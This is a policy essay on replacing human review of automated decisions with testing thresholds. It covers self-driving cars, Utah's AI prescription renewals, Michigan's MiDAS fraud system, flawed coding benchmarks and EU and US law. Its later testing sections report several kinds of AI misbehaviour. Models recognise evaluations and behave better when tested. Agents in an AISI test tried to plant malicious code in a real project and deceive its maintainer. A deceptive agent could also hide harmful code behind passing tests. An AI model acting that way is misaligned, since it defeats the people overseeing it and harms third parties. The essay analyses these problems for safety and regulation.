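Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can qualify as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Ministers must write safety principles intended to make such cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government says this is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk.

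The Act does not turn this into a crash rate, which would be hard to do. A regulator could remove crashes involving drunk or speeding drivers from the national figures, but it would also have to remove the miles those people drove, which nobody records. The Act is clearer about responsibility. A company must answer for how an authorised car drives, and a person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for driving offences while the car is driving itself. This makes that person much less likely to be blamed for a machine they could not control.

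The government has been putting the Act into effect in stages. In 2025 it asked for evidence on what the safety principles should contain, and it said it would bring forward pilots of driverless taxis and bus-like services to spring 2026. It planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, put its driverless cars on the road without meeting a numerical safety target. No federal agency has to approve a driverless system before release. In California, two state agencies issue permits after a company has tested its cars with safety drivers and then without them. Most of the statistical evidence about Waymo's safety therefore comes from cars that were already carrying passengers.

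Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. They took the human figures from police reports, limited them to the kinds of road Waymo used, and adjusted for where in each city its cars drove. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025, Waymo's own running count covered 127 million miles and showed about 90% fewer serious crashes.

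These differences are large and unlikely to come entirely from flaws in the method. But police never hear about many minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing before comparing human drivers with Waymo, which reports its crashes more completely. The human figures also include older cars without automatic braking. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has repeatedly cautioned that the mileage is too small to compare deaths, and that a good average can hide unacceptable behaviour in particular situations.

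A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses the complaint about older cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers generally and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Some of its authors also worked for Waymo. Both studies compare Waymo with ordinary drivers, including drunk ones, so neither shows that Waymo meets the British standard.

Waymo's failures around school buses illustrate Koopman's concern about particular situations. In 2025, officials in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed buses stopped to let children on or off. Federal regulators opened an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled its software to fix the problem. Few of these errors would appear in a comparison of injuries, because a car can pass many buses illegally before it hits a child.

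Waymo's cars still get human help in unclear situations. A car can send a request to a remote worker, who might suggest which lane to use around a blocked road. The worker does not steer, and the car's software can reject the advice. This arrangement can fail when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests about unlit traffic lights that answers came slowly, and some cars stopped and blocked traffic.

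### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic is much closer to the urgent-care clinic. State law normally requires a licensed professional to authorise a prescription. Utah waived this requirement under the terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

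A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. If the case fits its guidelines, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days of the drug. Otherwise it refers her to a physician. It cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

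The agreement reduces human review in three phases. In October 2026 Utah approved a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the terms of the Nolla plan.

| Physicians check | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
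| Every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |

Under Doctronic's agreement, physicians check renewals for 250 patients in total during the first phase. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same figure, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean 2,250 checks across the nine classes on the agreement's list. With 250 patients in total and 192 entries on the list, the software could move to the second phase before a physician had checked any renewals of some drugs.

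The list leaves out controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers, and Doctronic removed all injectable drugs. The list includes blood thinners and drugs for irregular heartbeat. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner could cause serious bleeding, but running out of one could lead to a stroke. HealthDay reports that the state dropped two drugs from the list after criticism.

The agreement lists several measures, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no passing score. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the software must show "consistent safety" before the second phase. The stated aim is for the software to match physicians, a lower standard than the argument against mandatory review requires. Even if physicians found no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still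 be about 1%.

Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its software's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study. It is only indirect evidence about renewals, because diagnosing a new illness is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug she has taken for years.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time.

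Out of 1,000 requests, that would mean 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would have questioned about 65 of them, and both physicians about 22. The 97% figure favors the software because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could only raise the rate of agreement. The physicians worked for Doctronic and could see what the software had recommended, so their agreement does not establish that a renewal was right, let alone that the software was better than they were. The state has started an independent review.

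Physicians also considered 31% of the software's referrals to them for clinical reasons "overly cautious". Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might get patients their medicine sooner, but it would also change the software the physicians had been checking. The agreement does not require the count of 250 to restart after such a change.

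After about three months, the state reported no serious safety incidents. On its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy rated the disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software had found possible vulnerabilities, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients. These results come from a period when physicians approved every renewal, so they are weak evidence of what would happen without that check. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

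The strongest local objection came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned about the pilot only after it began. In April the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement and that patients could otherwise stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years. The state refused the next day, saying physicians were still reviewing every decision. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but the pilot is designed to end that review. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

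The software also has less information than a patient's regular doctor may have. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to patients' health records a condition of the pilot. It weighed the advantages of access against usual practice, in which many doctors also approve renewals with limited information. The comparison is reasonable, but it sets a low standard for a new system if it means matching a busy doctor who renews a drug without checking the record.

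A more basic problem with relying on the software to refer difficult cases is that it won't refer its confident mistakes. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) compares human monitors in such arrangements to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student arrives at the office. In the third phase, a 10% sample would miss about nine in ten of these mistakes, and might find the others weeks after the patient had begun taking the drug.

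The newer pilots respond to some of these criticisms. Nolla met with the licensing board before winning approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need the state's written permission before they reduce human oversight. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah has also brought in outside evaluators. Oddly, each Nolla prescription still carries a clinician's name even though no clinician writes it. Doctronic's agreement similarly allows for a named prescriber and promises not to discipline him for relying on the software. That protects the physician, but his name could mislead a patient just as his signature on a decision he hadn't read could.

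### What the five cases have in common

| System | Numerical pass mark | Basis for the standard | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | Yes | Ten times better than pilots' record | Monitor it and abandon the landing if necessary |
| Collision avoidance | Yes | Fewer collisions than with no system | Carry out its instructions |
| IDx-DR | Yes | Preset accuracy goals | Take the photographs and examine referred patients |
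| Waymo | No | State permits | Answer the car's questions |
| Doctronic | No | Agreement with physicians | Approve every renewal in the first phase |

Each system has a bounded task. The autopilot lands on suitably equipped runways, TCAS instructs pilots to change altitude, and IDx-DR checks for one disease. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for listed drugs without changing them. Waymo has the broadest task, although its cars drive only in areas the company has chosen. They also need help with unusual situations more often than the other systems do.

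Their performance can also be measured. Engineers can record where an aircraft touches down and how far apart two aircraft pass, a reading centre can grade a photograph, and police and insurers record crashes. Renewals are harder to measure because a patient on the wrong dose may feel well for months. PHTI, an American institute that evaluates health technology, reported that participants in a workshop wanted standards for autonomous medical AI to be based on patients' health rather than on process measures. Utah has mostly measured whether the AI agrees with physicians. It still has to find out whether patients stay healthier, for example by counting how many later need hospital treatment for a side effect.

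Most of these systems can also hand a case they cannot manage to a person. Pilots can climb away and try the landing again, staff using IDx-DR can send a patient to a specialist when the images are too poor, and Doctronic's software can refer a patient to a physician. Collision avoidance systems cannot do this, because there is no time to ask anyone else.

Of the five systems, only automatic landing was clearly approved on the basis of a target well above human performance. Regulators gave up review of each decision in the other four for different reasons, such as better access to care or the need for two aircraft to cooperate.

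## What testing before approval can miss

Suppose the urgent-care clinic's software passes its test and the regulator lets it prescribe without a doctor's signature. The clinic's patients or the software may change after the test. The test itself may contain mistakes, and some AI systems can tell when they are being tested. These are reasons to doubt the argument's fourth premise, that such a test, backed by monitoring, is sufficient proof.

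### Different patients, different software

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases in a system's test and those it handles in use. In the invented comparison of 1,000 patients, the software chose the right treatment for 97% of simple infections, compared with 92% for the average doctor, but for 60% of kidney infections, compared with the doctor's 80%. One patient in ten had a kidney infection, and that share could rise if a nearby hospital began sending some of its patients to the clinic.

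| Share of patients with a kidney infection | Software's accuracy | Average doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in the test) | 93.3% | 90.8% |
| 20% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 85.9% | 88.4% |

At 30%, the software is worse than the average doctor, even though it treats each kind of infection as well as it did in the test. The clinic could detect this by recording how many patients it sees with each kind of infection and using the test results to recalculate the software's overall accuracy.

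That calculation would not reveal a change in how well a treatment works. If local bacteria become resistant to the drug the software usually recommends, patients will describe the same symptoms and get the same prescriptions, but fewer of them will recover. The clinic would find this out only by following up with patients.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that scores on standard tests do not reliably predict how AI behaves in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. This is a reason to keep measuring after approval, but it doesn't prove that the models were worse than doctors, who also give unsafe answers.

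The simplest way to guard against software changes is to lock the approved version, as the maker of IDx-DR did for its trial. But a locked version keeps its faults, and correcting them means testing again. The clinic could reduce the work of retesting by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases and having experts judge only the cases where the recommendations differ. If an update changes 300 of 30,000 recommendations, the experts judge only those 300. This works less well if the new version asks patients different questions, because the stored conversations don't contain the answers.

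Even a locked version can behave differently if it remembers earlier conversations. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that misleading material can enter a system's memory in one session and affect later ones. They want developers to test systems over long periods of realistic use, since a system that seems safe in any single exchange can become unsafe over many. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how often this happens. The clinic could avoid much of the problem by having the software start each visit with the patient's medical record and no memory of anyone else's.

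### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose 1,000 doctors each treat 100 patients a year for an unusual infection. Each doctor has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the infection and treating all 100 wrongly. Now suppose one AI system treats all 100,000 patients instead, with a 1% chance that it has the same misunderstanding despite passing its test.

| | 1,000 doctors | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of patients treated wrongly | 1,000 | 1,000 |
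| Chance that nobody is treated wrongly | Almost none | 99% |
| Chance that more than 2,000 are treated wrongly | About 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100,000 are treated wrongly | Practically none | 1% |

The average error is the same, but the AI system's worst case is about 50 times as bad as anything the doctors are likely to produce. Hospitals that could cope with 1,000 extra patients might not cope with 100,000. A regulator that looked only at average error would consider the two arrangements equally safe.

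The comparison makes the doctors look better than they are because it treats their mistakes as independent. Doctors read the same guidelines, and people who follow the same faulty rule will all make the same mistake. This happened with MiDAS, the system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over every week, so someone who worked in January, lost her job and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been earning while she claimed.

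The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency rechecked 14,454 fraud findings and reversed 6,872. Nearly 5,000 of the reversals (72%) were due to wage averaging. Staff had been involved in all of these cases, but they could not protect people from the averaging rule if they accepted it themselves.

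A single correction can fix a shared mistake for everybody, so the damage depends on how soon someone notices it. If the AI system treats 1% of patients first and the regulator waits to see how they do, a misunderstanding of the unusual infection harms 1,000 people instead of 100,000. But a gradual release gives little protection against harm that takes years to appear. Using several competing systems could also limit the damage, though less than it seems if their makers trained them on similar data.

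### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and automatic checks test whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, which is about 82 problems or a sixth of the whole test. Some checks required a specific function name or tested for features that weren't in the description.

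Faults like these should make models look worse than they are, but the models' training data also included some of the answers, which makes them look better. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original correction, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description.

Together, the two faults could make a system appear to outperform people when it doesn't. Suppose 82 of the 500 problems are impossible without inside knowledge. A human engineer solves 90% of the other 418 and none of the 82, for an overall score of 75%. A model solves only 85% of the 418 but reproduces memorized answers to 40 of the impossible ones, for an overall score of 79%. The model would pass a test that requires it to outperform people, even though the engineer does better on the 418 problems that the test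 measures fairly.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had checks so weak that an incomplete answer could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, a narrower category than "broken" because it excludes tasks that are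 too easy to pass.

For the clinic, the best remedy is a private test on patients who came in after the developer finished the software, so their cases cannot have been in its training data. Experts should check a sample of the answers marked right as well as those marked wrong. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that a model often failed, which is a poor way to find grading errors that let wrong answers pass. Some doubt will remain even after expert review, because reviewers can disagree about which tasks are broken. In the second audit, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while engineers who looked at the same suspicious tasks found 249.

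### Systems without a bounded task

Testers of the clinic's software can at least count wrong prescriptions. A *general-purpose* system, such as a chatbot that will attempt anything a user describes, has no single task to test. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, illustrate the difference with examples from policing. Developers of a face-matching tool decide beforehand what counts as a match, collect examples and count the errors. When an officer asks a chatbot to summarise a witness statement, it could write countless acceptable summaries, and a bad one may contain only true sentences but mislead by leaving something out.

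Relins and Birks conclude that good results in one setting are weak evidence of good results in another, and want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is adequate evidence. Their paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. The problem gets worse when a system can take actions. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 100 billion billion possible sequences. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing multi-step behaviour costs much more than testing single answers, so most companies that use agents cannot afford to test it reliably.

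A regulator can avoid some of this by approving a particular use of a model instead of the model itself. The clinic could use a general-purpose model to talk to patients but limit its decisions to a dozen possible prescriptions or a referral to a doctor. Relins and Birks warn that a tailored tool can look narrower than it is, because it keeps the underlying model's tendencies. Their warning applies to the conversation, since the model might tell a patient with chest pain not to worry. It still couldn't prescribe her an opioid if opioids aren't on the list. The clinic's test would have to cover what the software says to patients as well as what it prescribes.

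### Systems that can recognise a test

An AI system that can detect when it is being tested could behave differently during the test than in actual use, much as drivers slow down near speed cameras. Its test results would then be a poor guide to its behaviour after approval. Researchers call this ability to detect tests *evaluation awareness*.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked directly, these results do not show whether models consider the question unprompted or change their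 behaviour because of the answer.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found evidence that models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. After they trained models not to break rules in secret, the models did it much less often in tests. But the models also reasoned more often that they were being tested, and behaved better when they did, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

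*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites more reassuring research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were in a test. But it also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. A regulator with a testing threshold would have to treat that as a failure to pass, or developers would gain from building models that are good at spotting tests.

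The best remedy is to make the test as much like real use as possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the tasks in a test match those in use, the system should be equally suspicious of both, so its behavior in the test can still represent its behavior in use. The clinic could test its software on real patients while doctors still approve every prescription, without telling the software when that period ends. Developers can also compare how often a model mentions being in a test during evaluations and during ordinary use, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for the model it describes. That report cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

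This problem mainly concerns general-purpose models, which can reason about their situation. It is hard to see how IDx-DR, which analyzes photographs of the eye, could do so.

### Whether a reviewer would notice

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that some agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

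The maintainer's refusal shows that human review can prevent harm that automated safeguards have not stopped, but one success does not establish how often reviewers would catch such behaviour. The maintainer had good reason to be suspicious of an unexpected contribution from a stranger. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless changes from a trusted system would probably look less closely. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers who supervise coding agents often assume that code is correct if it passes its automatic tests, and that an agent will do what its plan says. A deceptive agent could write harmful code that passes the tests, or present a harmless plan and not follow it.

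AISI concluded that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Its staff learned of the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when a security monitor flagged unusual network traffic. AISI now plans to restrict internet access more tightly and to monitor tests as they run, so that software can block an action before it takes effect. These measures would work even when a reviewer is tired, but they can only block actions that someone has thought to forbid or detect.

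The incident may not generalise far, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and nearly all the actions came from one model. AISI also doesn't know how far the agents believed the situation was real. If they thought it was a simulation, they may have behaved worse than they would in ordinary use.

The incident happened partly because AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. The same mistake is possible in any approval system. For example, a regulator could let an approval for one version of the clinic's software cover a later version that can do more.

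### MiDAS and the removal of review without proof

Michigan let its MiDAS software accuse people of fraud without review from October 2013 to August 2015. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 federal appeals court decision, describes the software as following fixed rules, so it was much simpler than today's AI. Giving certain multiple-choice answers on its questionnaire, or not replying, led to a finding of fraud.

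The best figures for its errors come from the state's final review, which covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

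The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A reversal did not always mean the person owed nothing. The agency said most people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. It also reversed findings that relied on averaged wages unless the employer could supply weekly figures. So the 85% is the share of fraud findings the agency could not sustain, not the share of people who had been paid correctly.

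With an error rate that high, Michigan cannot have established beforehand that MiDAS identified fraud accurately. A random sample of 20 findings would have included about 17 that the agency later reversed. But to catch many of these errors, checkers would have needed to question the agency's rules, because anyone who accepted wage averaging would have marked those findings as right.

Some staff did raise concerns. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, an agency lawyer testified to having unsuccessfully recommended against the rules for finding fraud. The director turned off automatic findings after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The US Department of Labor then told the agency that federal rules did not allow an automated system to decide that someone had committed fraud.

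The MiDAS case is at least as strong an argument for a testing threshold as for human review. Any reasonable threshold would have kept MiDAS from acting alone, whereas review left many wrong findings in place. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes a settlement in which the agency agreed to keep collecting wage records that showed which week each payment belonged to. This directly corrects the cause of thousands of wrong findings, which a reviewer working from quarterly figures could not do.

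### What monitoring can find after approval

Suppose the clinic's software writes 10,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check a random 5% of them. If the software's error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the monthly sample should contain about 15 errors instead of about 5, and the doctors would probably notice within a month. A fault that affects only a few patients is easier to miss.

| Patients affected in a month | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
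|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

These chances assume that a doctor who sees the error recognises it. He may miss it if the software failed to ask about back pain, because the record will then describe a simple infection and the prescription will look right. The clinic could have him phone some of the patients and decide on a treatment before he sees what the software chose. It could also review every prescription of its most dangerous drugs, because a small random sample is likely to miss rare disasters.

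Incident reports can reveal rare disasters because they can come from any patient. A hospital that admits a woman with a severe drug reaction can tell the clinic, even if her case wasn't in the sample. But reports don't reveal the error rate, and many victims never report what happened. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases from the period, about 7%, although the state later reversed about 70% of the rest. Some people may not have understood that the agency was accusing them of fraud. The district court found that the agency's questionnaires did not make this clear, while the appeals court left open whether they were unconstitutional. A patient who recovers slowly on the wrong antibiotic is even less likely to complain, since she may never learn that there was a better one.

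Revocable approval relies on audits and reports to detect problems, and a regulator can act on them only if it has decided in advance which results are bad enough to revoke approval. Michigan stopped new automatic findings by switching off one feature, but correcting the old ones took far longer. The state finished its review two years later and promised refunds of $20.8 million. In January 2024, more than eight years after the switch-off, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Compensation can repay a seized tax refund but can't reverse a death caused by a prescription.

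Withdrawing approval also requires somebody to take over the work. If the clinic has let most of its doctors go, suspending the software will leave patients waiting for treatment, so the regulator may hesitate to act on early signs of trouble. It could require the clinic to keep enough doctors employed and in practice to take over, but paying them would use up some of the money the clinic saved by ending review.

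## Whether the law could put a threshold in place of human review

Even if the urgent-care clinic's software passed a demanding test, the clinic could drop the doctor's signature only where the law allowed it. The EU's AI Act leaves some room for that. Other laws require a person to take part in the decision, however accurate the software is.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in medicine, hiring, credit scoring and public administration. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint it in full. Its aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must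 be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation
- stop it safely

Being able to override a decision is different from having to approve it. The clinic might comply without anyone signing each prescription if its doctors watched the software's results and could both reverse a prescription and switch the software off.

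The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

This double check can increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people, 900 of them correctly, and each of the two checkers confirms 90% of the correct matches and 20% of the wrong ones. If the checkers judge independently, they will both confirm only 4 of the 100 wrong matches, but at least one of them will reject 171 of the correct ones, so mistakes rise from 100 to 175. The check still makes sense if wrongly identifying someone is much worse than missing a match.

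Article 14 has no exception for systems whose decisions get worse when people intervene. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed stopping overseers from interfering in such cases, but the final text omitted this. A developer could still plausibly argue that reviewing every decision would defeat the article's purpose if it increased the risks, and that monitoring the system as a whole is the proportionate measure. A ban on overrides, like the one pilots follow for collision avoidance, would be harder to defend because the article requires that somebody be able to override the system in any particular situation.

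The article warns only about automation bias, where people trust a system too much. It does not mention the opposite mistake of overruling a system that is right, which is how review does harm.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to maintain it throughout their lifetime. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions, but the article sets no numerical minimum and requires no comparison with people. A high score does not release a developer from the human oversight requirement in Article 14, which is meant particularly for risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. Because oversight must match the risk, greater accuracy could justify lighter oversight, but the Act does not specify by how much.

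No court has settled these points, because the duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

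### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as a refused loan does. An organisation can make such a decision only when a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Someone who has consented or signed a contract can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The rules are tighter for health data, so the clinic would usually need its patients' explicit consent.

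None of these exceptions depends on accuracy. A lender could use a mediocre system on customers who consented to it, while a benefits office might need a new law before it could act on an excellent system's refusals. Article 22 doesn't set a testing threshold, but a country could write one into that law as one of its safeguards.

Adding a person does not always take a decision outside Article 22. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

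The ruling makes it harder for lenders to avoid the law by having loan officers rubber-stamp a score. But if a score is very accurate, good officers will follow it nearly every time, and their records will look much like those of officers who follow it without thinking. Lenders therefore have an incentive to make officers depart from the score more often, even if their decisions get worse, because that is the easiest way to show that the officers really decide. A better way would be to record what the officers considered that the score left out.

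The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation can now make most of its significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement, as long as it tells each person about the decision and lets them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for health data and other sensitive information. The new rule resembles the arrangement in which the benefits office hears appeals instead of reviewing every claim. But the organisation does not have to prove that its system decides better than its staff, so Parliament removed a requirement for review without replacing it with a threshold.

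### A decision reserved for clinicians

By contrast, California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to help process requests for treatment, but allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse one as medically unnecessary. No test result can exempt an insurer from this rule.

The law lets software approve a request, but a professional must judge any request that the software would refuse. Patients whose requests the software approves get their treatment sooner. The professional may approve some treatment that a patient doesn't need, which costs the insurer money, but that is easier to accept than wrongly refusing an operation.

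### Licensing AI as a clinician

Several American proposals come closer to a testing threshold by treating an AI system as a new kind of medical practitioner. The physician Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed one in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, an AI system would first pass tests for each function its developer wanted it to perform, then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited health system. A federal digital licensing board would oversee the scheme, while the FDA assessed products before release and state medical boards handled discipline. The developer would rerun updated tests every year, and the boards could put a system on probation, require changes to it, or suspend or revoke its licence.

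Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel endorsed the approach in *JAMA* in April 2026 and specified a pass mark for the exams. Bergman told Penn LDI that the AI would need to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. Clinicians would then review its work on a set number of real patients. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would certify it for a particular role and setting, and the licence would lapse after one or two years unless renewed.

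Half of human candidates reach the median by definition, so this is not an exceptionally high bar. It falls short of the superiority that Emanuel's own argument against mandatory review requires. Exams also supply the facts of each case, so they don't address Wachter's concern about who gathers those facts. The supervised period could address it, but the interview gives no pass mark for that period beyond "adequate performance". In Bergman's example, even the licensed AI could not prescribe without a clinician, though it could take a patient's history and recommend what to do.

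Bergman also wants each health system to test the AI on its own patients, which would catch some distribution shift that a national exam would miss.

The federal Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced that January, is much simpler. It would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe a drug if a state had authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill contains no accuracy standard of its own. The FDA can clear many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which doesn't show that they outperform doctors. Congress has not passed the bill.

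### The Cicero Institute's model bill

The most detailed proposal is the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), which the group revised in August. Members of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation of state legislators and businesses that writes model laws, have submitted a nearly identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. ALEC's members debate and vote on drafts before any becomes official policy.

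The bill would license the company that runs the AI. Class A licences are for clinical services that don't rely on FDA clearance, Class B licences are for software that the FDA has already cleared, and Class C licences are for therapy, coaching or monitoring that doesn't involve making a diagnosis. Each licence also has an autonomy level:

- L0: the system doesn't need a licence, but its operator wants one, for example to get paid by insurers.
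- L1: it gives advice about critical or urgent conditions.
- L2: it acts under the supervision of a clinician who can intervene.
- L3: it acts without a person supervising each case.

The urgent-care clinic's software would need a Class A licence at level L3 to treat patients by itself, assuming the FDA had not cleared it. It could then prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances.

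A new licence is normally provisional for two years, although a company can apply to shorten this. During that period the director of the state's licensing agency may limit where the AI operates or how many patients it treats, and may require physicians to check a set number of its decisions, but doesn't have to do any of these. The limits on location and numbers are meant to introduce the AI gradually, but they don't apply to some patients whom a physician refers, including people who are terminally ill or have several chronic conditions.

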